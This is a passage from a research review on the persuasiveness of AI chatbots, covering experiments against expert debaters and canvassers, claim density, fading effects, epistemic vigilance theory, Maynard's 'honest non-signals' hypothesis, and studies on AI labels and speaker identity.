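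The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary facts-and-evidence prompt. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no measurable effect on persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A chatbot pushed to produce many facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones that support its case.

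Newer models may produce even more claims. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot with the same persuasion prompt made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 across the 2025 experiments. The researchers attribute the increase to the newer model, although they did not compare the two models directly.

### Debaters, canvassers and the best of the public

If chatbots persuade by supplying information quickly, they should out-persuade even very skilled people who have to type. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a set of four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy proposals. The researchers instructed all the AI models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, to argue with facts and evidence. Participants did not know whether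 they were talking to a person or an AI.

The human persuaders came from five groups. Members of the public, recruited online, provided a baseline. The best of 1,154 others qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them later returned for coaching. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

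| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

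Selection and training helped people, since the debaters were almost twice as persuasive as random laypeople. But no individual did better than the AI, which had an estimated effect of 13.9 points, compared with 9.9 for the best persuader, a coached debater. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which can hide exceptional talent. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance alone would produce about 16.

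In the coaching, 43 debaters practised against the AI and saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's attitude. They could also pick any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. The table understates the improvement because its first four rows use the AI's average over three experiments, while the last uses its result in the coaching experiment alone. When the debaters are compared with the AI in the same experiment each time, the gap narrows from 6.0 points to 4.1.

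The setting may have favoured the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and a canvasser's skills may depend on voice and presence. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better than a world-champion debater.

### Slowing the AI down

In ordinary conditions, the AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a slowed AI whose messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive, which brought it level with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

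The slowed AI's conversations had as many turns as the ordinary AI's, so keeping people talking longer cannot explain the ordinary AI's advantage. Participants' ratings also suggest that information mattered. They rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower than the ordinary one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they felt they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much, and people found the slowed AI more human-like.

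This experiment shows that speed and length together make the AI more persuasive. It does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because shorter messages also leave less room for explanation, examples and replies to objections. Two further analyses support claim density as an explanation. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The 89% figure is based on group averages, which leave out most of the differences between individuals, so counting claims would not necessarily predict who changes their mind.

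Each additional claim seems to add less than the one before. At the 2025 experiments' rate of 0.30 points per claim, the ordinary AI's 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 points, almost twice the observed difference. The results fit better if each doubling of the number of claims adds a similar amount, perhaps two or three points. The debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, which should then have gained them between one and two points, consistent with their result.

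The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters fits less well. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made 12 claims and only matched their effect, when it should have been ahead by roughly three points. Perhaps the debaters chose stronger claims, or made up the difference with skills that the count does not measure.

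### Donations and lasting effects

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain what donations concretely achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p, while the canvassers raised it by 7p. The latest analysis puts the AI's effect at just over three times the canvassers'. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

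It is less clear that the quantity of information explains this result. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but did not collect more signatures (−0.15). In the donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion mechanisms they were asked about. The largest gap was for helping people plan how to act, but participants may have rated the AI higher on everything simply because they felt convinced. This experiment did not include a slowed AI, which would have shown whether speed and length mattered for donations too.

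Most of the AI's effect on attitudes was gone within a year. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. The AI's lead was down to 1.5 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

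A larger share of the change remained in the 2025 experiments (36% to 42% for GPT-4o), but that follow-up came only one month after the conversations. Because the follow-up times differ, it is impossible to tell whether the effects measured later faded faster or had longer to fade.

### Why more claims might persuade

The elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory from the 1980s, describes two ways a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, people think carefully about the arguments. On the peripheral route, they rely on simpler cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or famous. Which route dominates depends on how much thought, or "elaboration", a person is willing and able to give. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) gave an early statement of the idea and tested it with students.

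In a later experiment, reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann showed students a magazine advertisement with either strong or weak arguments, presented by either sports stars or ordinary people. The quality of the arguments had more influence on students for whom the product was relevant, while the choice of presenter had more influence on the others.

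Hölbling and colleagues suggest that language models are strongest on the central route, because they reason and cite evidence, while people are better at the emotional and personal cues of the peripheral route. However, a large number of claims could persuade by either route. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be using mental shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three, perhaps because they took the number itself as a sign that the case was strong.

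Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility alongside two others that they cannot rule out with their data. Each claim might add a little persuasion. Alternatively, most claims might do nothing, and a longer list might be more likely to include one that matters to a particular listener. If each claim independently had a 5% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one of n claims did would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 14% for three claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. These returns diminish, as they do in the experiments, but returns could also diminish if each new claim added less because it overlapped with earlier ones.

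Researchers could test these explanations by having a chatbot make 12 different claims to one group and restate three claims four times each to another, in messages of the same length. If people treat a long list as a sign of strength, the restated claims should work almost as well on those who pay little attention. If the content matters, the 12 different claims should be more persuasive. Researchers could also tell some participants that the policy would affect them next year. This personal stake should make the number of claims matter less and the quality of the arguments matter more.

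It would take a different experiment to tell whether many claims persuade people by adding up or because one of them happens to matter to the listener. Researchers could first find out which argument each person considers most relevant, then later present it either alone or with 11 others. The single argument should persuade nearly as well as all 12 if only one matters, but clearly less well if every claim contributes. The small gains from personalisation don't rule out the single-argument explanation, because someone's age and party may be poor guides to which argument will matter to them.

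Existing evidence does not settle whether people respond to the number of claims or weigh each one carefully. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which fits the idea that people treat the number of claims as a cue. But this would also happen if people weighed each claim carefully and could not tell which were false. The AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points compared with 5.4). That result is also ambiguous, because these people had more to learn but were less able to judge what they read.

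The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes formed with little thought will fade faster. If the AI's long, rapid messages had worked mainly by leaving people no time to think of objections, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. At the follow-up, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders'. But both remaining effects were so small, and their intervals so wide, that the true shares could be equal, or the human persuaders' could be larger.

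## How people check what they are told, and whether chatbots escape the check

People may weigh a chatbot's claims one by one or let a long list of them pass, depending partly on how they check what anyone tells them. Psychologists disagree about how this checking works. Some think people assess a message while working out what it means. Others think people believe a message as soon as they understand it, and need extra effort to reject it. A more recent argument is that chatbots get past these checks because they have the qualities people look for in a trustworthy speaker.

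### Checks on the speaker

The theory of epistemic vigilance starts from a conflict of interest. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to influence their listeners, which a false statement may do as well as a true one. Sperber and colleagues argue that without some defence against deception, listeners would lose so much from it that communication would no longer benefit them. People still listen to each other, so the ability to check messages probably evolved alongside the ability to send them.

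A reliable speaker has to know the facts and be willing to share them. Both can vary with the subject and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, who is a good guide to Japanese prints but a less reliable one when she is selling a print. Assessing both for every speaker takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the trustworthiness of faces they had seen for a tenth of a second. These judgements correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. Quick impressions can still be wrong when they agree with slower ones. People are bad at telling from behaviour whether someone is lying, even when the speaker is a three-year-old child.

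A speaker's record is a better guide, and children use it early. Three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been right before, and from people described to them as kind. By age four, they can predict that a dishonest person will tell them something false.

### Checks on the message

Listeners can also reject a message because of its content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, and the sentence may contradict one of them. Suppose someone believes that Gil is a doctor, and then Lucy says that Gil is 22. Medical training takes many years, so the listener has to doubt either Lucy or the belief about Gil's job. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make whichever change disturbs their other beliefs least.

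This check takes little effort because it uses only the beliefs that have already come to mind. It can miss false claims when a person knows little about the subject, because they have few beliefs for those claims to contradict.

Speakers who expect doubt can offer an argument. In another of the paper's examples, Andy thinks that his friend Steve is single. Barbara suspects otherwise, but mentions only that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy can work out for himself that Steve may have a girlfriend there. Dan Sperber and his co-author Hugo Mercier think that people reason mainly to convince others and to judge the arguments they hear, which would explain why people are so much better at defending their own opinions than at questioning them. On this account, vigilance is also different from stubbornness, because a vigilant listener should change her mind when she hears a good argument.

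### Believing first and doubting afterwards

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, argued that people believe every statement they understand, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes time and effort. They traced this view to the philosopher Spinoza. They compared the mind to a library that labels only its fiction, so that a new novel looks like non-fiction until a librarian has read and labelled it.

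In their experiment, thirty-five students tried to learn what they thought were Hopi words from statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor". After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. The interruption made no real difference for true statements, which students later identified correctly 55% of the time without a tone and 58% with one. For false statements the figure fell from 55% to 35%, and students more often remembered them as true. This is what one would expect if the students had first believed the statements and then run out of time to mark them as false. However, each student saw only two interrupted false statements, so the 35% figure is based on about 70 answers.

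*You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), a later paper from Gilbert's group, reports that false information about a criminal defendant influenced the sentences chosen by participants who were distracted while reading it. If the theory is right, a chatbot that makes dozens of claims in 15 minutes may leave people no time to reject any of them. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* raises a similar concern about people who look up health advice under stress or time pressure.

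Sperber and colleagues object that the students had no reason to care about the Hopi statements, since nothing follows from learning that a twyrin is not a doctor. They cite *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005), in which 20 students saw faces paired with statements that were true or false of the person. A student who learns that someone does not own a television can infer that the person is probably unusual, but learns almost nothing from being told that someone does not walk barefoot to work. Interruptions made students misremember false statements as true only when knowing they were false was uninformative, as in the barefoot example.

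In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in how believable they were. The bias towards "true" disappeared for implausible statements, which people seemed to register as false from the start.

Another difficulty is that the Hopi experiment measured right and wrong answers, which mix memory with guessing. Gilbert and colleagues looked for a tendency to guess "true" and found none. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) used a statistical model that estimates memory and guessing separately. In the experiment, 208 people read advertising claims for invented brands, most of them with a badge that declared the claim true or false. If people mentally label only falsehoods, they should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones. Among people who saw mostly true claims,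 the estimated chance of remembering a recognised claim's badge was 62% for "true" and 66% for "false". Among people who saw mostly false claims, it was 61% for "true" and 57% for "false". These differences were small enough to be due to chance. Nobody interrupted the participants, so the experiment tests the labelling idea but not what happens when a reader is hurried.

Gilbert's view still has defenders. In the *Processing of veracity cues* experiments, people who read descriptions of events mistook false details for true ones more often than the reverse. The philosophy paper *Belief* argues that information people take in while distracted works as a belief, because they then draw conclusions from it.

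On balance, people do not seem to believe everything they understand, at least when a claim is implausible or when learning that it is false would be informative. Many of a chatbot's claims meet neither condition. "Rents in Leeds rose by 8% last year" sounds plausible, and someone who learns that it is false still has little idea how rents changed. People may therefore be least protected against ordinary-sounding statistics, which persuasive chatbots supply in large numbers. The comparison with the Hopi experiment is loose, however, because Gilbert's students learned which statements were false and then forgot, whereas people talking with a chatbot have to notice a falsehood on their own.

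### Why mass persuasion mostly fails

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier later made a broader case that people are hard to fool. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) summarises the book's evidence that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. With a few exceptions, propaganda, advertising and religious missions have changed few minds. People doubt new claims, especially when these conflict with what they already believe or come from an unfamiliar source.

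Some of the evidence on chatbots fits Mercier's account. Chatbots hardly moved Americans' preferences between two presidential candidates they already knew well, and most of the AI's effect on attitudes to British policies disappeared within a year. But one conversation with the AI, an unfamiliar source, initially shifted those attitudes by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, which Mercier's account does not obviously predict.

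The format may explain part of the difference. A poster gives everyone the same short message, while someone talking with a chatbot can raise an objection and get an answer. If reasoning exists so that people can exchange arguments, a conversation full of arguments should persuade vigilant listeners better than a slogan. Researchers also measure different outcomes. Those who study mass campaigns often look at votes or sales, while most chatbot experiments record a rating a few minutes after the conversation.

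### Maynard's argument

Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University offers a different explanation. He suggests that chatbots may get past people's vigilance without deceiving anyone. His argument runs as follows:

1. People check messages for reasons to doubt them, and provisionally accept a message if they find none.
2. In a human speaker, fluency, warmth and effort are informative because they are costly. Speaking clearly about a difficult subject takes knowledge, and attending closely to someone else's problem takes time.
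3. A chatbot produces all of these at almost no cost, so they reveal little about whether its answer is right or whether it has the user's interests at heart.
4. A chatbot shows no motive of its own. It earns no commission and is not running for office, so the usual trigger for suspicion is missing.
5. People therefore tend to accept what a chatbot tells them by default.

Maynard calls qualities such as a chatbot's clarity "honest non-signals". A person who explains inheritance tax in clear, well-organised paragraphs has probably studied it, but a chatbot writes equally clear paragraphs whether its answer is correct or invented. Maynard calls the chatbot's clarity honest because it is real, and a non-signal because it does not indicate knowledge as it would in a person.

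People already ignore many claims that are easy to make, such as an advertisement's boast that a product is the best on the market. Maynard gives several reasons why they might not ignore a chatbot's fluency. Everyone knows that a boast takes no effort, whereas a detailed answer looks like hard work. Advertisers also have an obvious interest in the sale. And an advertisement addresses everybody, while a chatbot responds to the particular question, which would show care in a person.

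The argument applies to accurate chatbots as well as inaccurate ones. Maynard accepts that easy trust can do good, for instance when someone who cannot afford a lawyer gets sound legal information. But he worries that people who get used to accepting good answers without checking them will accept bad ones in the same way. He presents all this as a hypothesis that researchers have not yet tested directly. He also expects the effect to be weaker when people have been warned, face an important decision, know the subject well or compare the chatbot with other sources.

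The conclusion holds only if people respond to fluency and warmth in a chatbot as they would in a person, an assumption missing from the numbered steps. Most users know they are talking to a machine, but Maynard argues that these cues may affect them anyway, by triggering habits of judgement that people developed for dealing with each other.

A bigger problem is that the argument mostly concerns checks on the speaker. A listener who finds nothing suspicious about a chatbot can still notice that its claims contradict her own beliefs. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. These people had more room to move up the scale, so the comparison does not show that they are easier to persuade. But they had a reason to doubt the chatbot from the start, so acceptance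 by default cannot fully explain why they moved.

Appearing to have no motive does not seem essential to a chatbot's persuasiveness either. People usually become more critical when they recognise an attempt to persuade them, and Maynard doubts that a helpful assistant triggers this reaction. But participants in the 2024 and 2025 election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their preferences.

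### The study Maynard starts from

Maynard opens with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which he says showed that AI-written messages changed attitudes significantly more than human-written ones. The experiments made no such comparison, since no human persuaders took part and an AI also wrote the static messages that the researchers compared with conversations.

The error matters because Maynard uses the result to ask why people who resist persuasion by other people give in to AI. When he wrote, the evidence that AI was the better persuader was still mixed. Later experiments with champion debaters by Hackenburg and colleagues show that there is something to explain, but they also point to a different answer, since the AI lost its lead over coached debaters when its messages were shorter and slower. Its sentences were presumably just as polished, and it still had no personal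 stake in the outcome, so polish and apparent neutrality cannot have been enough to put it ahead.

### Fluency and judged truth

Research on how people judge truth gives some support to Maynard's second premise. Statements that are easy to take in feel truer, and he cites experiments by Fazio and colleagues (2015) in which this happened even when people knew enough to recognize the statements as false. He also writes that the effect persists despite explicit warnings, citing a 2017 paper by Nadarevic and Aßfalg whose subtitle is "Warnings reduce the repetition-based truth effect". A reduced effect can still persist, but if a warning is enough to reduce it, people have more control over it than Maynard's wording suggests.

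This research is also about a slightly different kind of fluency from Maynard's. Psychologists use "processing fluency" for the ease with which a listener takes in a statement, for example because he has heard it before, whereas Maynard's premise is about the ease with which a speaker produces one. A physicist can lecture for an hour without hesitating and still be very hard to follow, so a speaker's fluency does not guarantee the processing fluency that makes statements feel true.

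Ease of reading may not matter much. *Processing of veracity cues* found that it made little difference to how often people mistook false information for true. In an experiment on budget advice, described below, friendlier and more personal answers were easier to read but, on their own, less persuasive.

Speed may be a more important cue than polish. When people talk, a quick and detailed reply suggests that the speaker knows the subject, while a long pause suggests that they are searching for an answer. The slowed AI's pauses may therefore have made it seem less knowledgeable. Researchers could test this by delaying an AI's replies without shortening them.

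### Warmth and personal attention

*Personalized to Persuade* tested two of the cues in Maynard's argument, warmth and attention to the individual. 407 British adults read about a fictional city that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed the risks and recommended setting money aside for them. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with a chatbot that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

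The chatbot used the same counterarguments with everyone, but the researchers randomly varied how it presented them. Half of the participants got a warm version with friendly greetings, praise for their questions and emojis. Separately, the researchers chose half of all participants to get explanations with analogies from their own job, studies or hobbies. This made four groups, including one that got a plain assistant with neither feature.

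The plain assistant was the most persuasive, although it should have been the least persuasive if people treat warmth and personal attention as signs of goodwill. Adding only warmth reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points, as did adding only personal analogies. The version with both features came within 4 points of the plain one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither feature measurably changed how much people trusted the assistant.

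Several explanations are possible. Praise and personal references may have looked like a sales technique and made people suspicious. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The personal analogies added about 21 words to each answer but no information about the flood budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, warmth and personal analogies no longer had a clear effect on their own, but each still offset the other.

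The size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting effects about a third larger than those it found, and small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size. A cautious reading is that warmth and personal analogies did not help. The evidence that they did harm is weaker.

The result counts against Maynard's account but does not disprove it. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, at about 4.5 out of 7. The experiment therefore compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one, and the neutral version may already have had whatever benefit warmth brings. Greetings and emojis are also a crude form of warmth. Earlier research cited in *Personalized to Persuade* found that people who saw a chatbot as warmer gave more to charity, but this was a correlation, and generous people may see more warmth in others.

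Perceived competence may matter more. People who rated the assistant as more competent moved further from the experts, while people who felt more emotional trust in it moved less. Participants gave these ratings after making their decisions, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because it had already convinced them.

All four versions strongly influenced decisions. Between 54% and 60% of participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking with the assistant, and only 9.5% switched the other way. *Personalized to Persuade* interprets this as a sign that people defer to an AI more readily than to experts. The design cannot show that, because the experts had one written statement, while the assistant always came second and answered questions. A human critic in the same position might have been just as persuasive.

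### Whether people can learn to discount the cues

Maynard himself raises the objection that people learn much of their vigilance. People became more sceptical of advertisements over the twentieth century as they saw more of them, and they might likewise learn that a chatbot's fluency means little. Even three-year-olds keep track of who has been right, so it seems reasonable to expect adults to learn this.

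People show signs of such learning when they can catch a chatbot's mistakes. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had spotted a wrong answer from Claude started following it less within ten questions.

Outside a quiz, people only sometimes find out whether what they were told was right. A programmer soon finds out when a chatbot's code does not run, but someone who hears a false figure about hospital waiting times may never discover the mistake. People could therefore become wary of a chatbot's code but keep trusting what it says about politics, even if it is wrong about politics more often.

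A second obstacle is that people may learn how reliable a chatbot is on average without being able to tell which of its claims are wrong. Suppose a chatbot sounds equally sure of everything, and a listener knows that 81% of its claims are accurate, the average in the 2025 experiments. From its tone alone, the listener can only give each claim an 81% chance of being true. A human expert who slows down or says "I think" gives listeners more clues. Maynard therefore suggests testing chatbots that express uncertainty when they have reason to. This would help only if the hedges appeared mainly on the wrong claims, because hedging every claim would not help listeners tell which ones to doubt.

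### Good arguments also persuade vigilant people

People may be right to change their minds when a chatbot gives them relevant facts they did not know, so a large shift in attitudes does not show that their vigilance failed. The experiments on conspiracy theories are the clearest example, because the chatbot answered people's own evidence and moved them away from beliefs that were mostly false. The success of the prompt telling chatbots to use facts and evidence also fits this explanation. To show that chatbots bypass vigilance, researchers would have to find that people accept weak arguments from a chatbot too easily, for instance more easily than the same arguments from a person.

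However, people who weigh an argument still have to trust the speaker to some extent. Andy can judge for himself what Steve's trips to New York suggest, but unless he already knew about them, he has to take Barbara's word that they happened. Someone discussing rent control with a chatbot is in the same position. She can see that a 30% fall in housebuilding would be a reason to oppose rent control, but she cannot tell from the conversation whether the fall happened. If the figure is false, she may reason well and still reach a false conclusion.

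A narrower version of Maynard's argument, based on the number of claims, could still hold. A person who can produce 20 relevant facts about housing policy in ten minutes has almost certainly studied it, and would risk embarrassment if many were wrong. A chatbot can produce 20 facts on nearly any subject, some of which may be invented. If people take the number of facts as a sign of expertise, that number is an honest non-signal in Maynard's sense when it comes from a chatbot. It is also a better candidate than warmth or polish, because chatbots that made more claims were usually more persuasive.

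Participants in the 2026 experiments with debaters did not know whether they were talking with a person or an AI, so it would have been reasonable for them to treat a long list of facts as a sign of expertise. It would be a mistake to judge a known chatbot by the same standard. To test directly whether people rely on this cue, researchers could tell some participants in advance that the speaker can produce dozens of facts on any topic, and that its fluency does not show whether they are true. If the warned participants changed their views much less than the others, people probably do rely on the number of facts. If they changed their views just as much, the content of the claims would better explain the persuasion.

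### Are sophisticated users more exposed?

Maynard ends by speculating that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable to chatbots, despite the common assumption that education protects against manipulation. He calls this the "intelligent user trap". Such users may use chatbots more and build them into their daily work, so the chatbot's suggestions begin to feel like their own ideas. They may also be overconfident about spotting errors, or watch for the wrong ones. For example, a programmer might catch every invented function name but not notice that the chatbot has shaped how she thinks about the problem.

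Maynard also draws on research by Kahan and colleagues, who found that people who were better with numbers disagreed more along party lines, because they used their skill to defend conclusions they already favoured. He suggests that clever people might defend an idea they got from a chatbot in the same way. But this research could equally predict that a chatbot should find such people harder to persuade, because they are good at defending their existing beliefs. Their skill would work in the chatbot's favour only after it had changed their minds, or when they had no opinion to begin with.

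*Personalized to Persuade* provides some evidence for the trap. Participants who said they were more familiar with AI were more likely to reject the experts' budget, as the assistant's arguments implied they should, even though they rated the assistant as less competent. They may have overestimated their ability to judge its advice. But their confidence in the experts did not fall measurably further than other people's, and the budget question had no right answer, so following the assistant was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers measured familiarity by asking people how well they knew seven AI-related items, so the measure may partly reflect self-confidence. They also cite a study that used objective tests and found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it.

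The evidence on exposure is just as ambiguous. In the same experiment, people who used chatbots more often trusted the assistant more. This could mean that use builds trust, or that trusting people use chatbots more. Maynard also cites a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. He rightly warns that this does not show AI use weakens critical thinking. The survey finding also fits poorly with his suggestion that sophisticated people are the heaviest users.

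Knowing the subject seems to protect people more than being familiar with the technology. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, as one would expect if they had more beliefs to check its claims against. A doctor may therefore be hard to mislead about medicine but no better protected than anyone else when she asks a chatbot about pensions.

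## What changes when people know the speaker is a machine or has a motive

Researchers can test how much a chatbot's identity and motives matter to its listeners by keeping the chatbot the same and changing only what people believe about it. Telling people that a chatbot is an AI usually makes little difference to how far it persuades them, but telling them that someone has instructed it to change their minds can cut its persuasive effect by about half.

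### The same chatbot as an AI or an expert

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's success against conspiracy theories depends on people knowing that it is an AI. People might trust a machine because it belongs to no political party, or find it easier to admit a mistake to a machine than to a person. Of the 955 participants, 506 described a conspiracy theory they believed, and 449 described another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. All of them exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which used facts and evidence to argue against the belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others they were talking with an "expert". They also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style.

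Neither change made a measurable difference. Confidence in the conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, whoever people thought they were talking to.

Some participants doubted that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the rest split the same way, about two thirds of the group believed the expert was human. A real difference of 3 points between a human and an AI would then have shown up as about 2 points, so disbelief could hide only a small effect. The result also held when the researchers excluded everyone who suspected an AI.

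Boissin and colleagues also calculated that the data favoured a model without identity or writing style by about 518,000 to 1. But the simpler model dropped six terms at once, including several complicated interactions. If each term contributed equally, the odds against each would be about 9 to 1, which is decent evidence but far from proof that identity has no effect.

### Labels on AI-written messages

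Experiments with written messages give a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the same text to an expert AI model, a human policy expert or nobody. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points. Messages with the AI label raised support by 1.0 point less than those with the human label (interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more). The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points.

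Among people who believed the label they saw, the human expert's advantage grew to 1.8 points (interval −0.1 to 3.7). This comparison is less reliable because it excluded 74 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. People may slightly prefer a human expert, but the message mattered much more than the label.

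Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested such a notice with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot. One group saw the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it. Their support for the policy rose by 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 points in a group that saw no label.

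In every group, labelled or not, 98% or 99% of participants knew that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. This experiment shows that most chatbot users don't need a label to know they are talking to an AI. It can't show how participants would have reacted to the same words from a person, because hardly anyone thought they were talking to one.

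*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared human and AI persuaders in Hebrew Telegram conversations about five yes-or-no policy questions. Participants knew in advance whether their partner was a person or a GPT-4 bot. They changed 24% of their answers after talking with a person and 19% after talking with the bot, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 people in each group. The human partners wrote their own messages, so the wording differed between the groups as well as the speaker's identity. Knowing the speaker's identity may have had no effect, or the difference in wording may have cancelled it out.

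### Arguing less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which the speaker's identity did affect persuasion. Geoff Tomaino, a marketing researcher at the University of Florida, published them with S. Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking with another participant, and others knew they were talking with an AI. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position. Participants who knew they were talking with an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

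Participants who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed openly less often in what they wrote, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

Tomaino and Jung explain the result as follows:

1. Changing someone's mind is satisfying, so people like to argue with someone who seems persuadable.
2. People think an AI is hard to persuade. In pilot studies, many described it as unable to really hold an opinion, or as having a fixed, hard-coded position.
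3. They therefore see little point in arguing with it.
4. Arguing makes people think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. People who do not argue miss this protection and are easier to persuade.

Huang, Suri and Sénécal (2025), in *Negotiating Dissatisfactory Outcomes*, likewise report that consumers do not consider an AI a good target for persuasion.

Tomaino and Jung also tested their explanation. When they told participants that the AI could be persuaded, people argued with it more and its advantage over the supposed human shrank. The same happened when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. When participants read a message they could not answer, the AI had no advantage.

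People did not find the AI's one-way written message more persuasive than another participant's, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that they just respect an AI's opinion more. The AI's advantage seems to depend on people being able to object and choosing not to. Tomaino describes only the direction of these effects, so it is unclear how much the lack of objections adds to persuasion.

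### How both results can hold

The studies differ in who the AI was competing with, what people discussed and whether they could reply:

| Research | Speaker people believed in | Format | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | AI or expert | Two-round conversation | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | No measurable difference |
| Gallegos and colleagues | AI or human policy expert | One written message | Little-discussed policies | No measurable difference |
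| Tomaino | AI or another participant | Conversation | Matters of opinion | AI more persuasive |
| Tomaino, variation | AI or another person | One-way message | Matters of opinion | No advantage for the AI |

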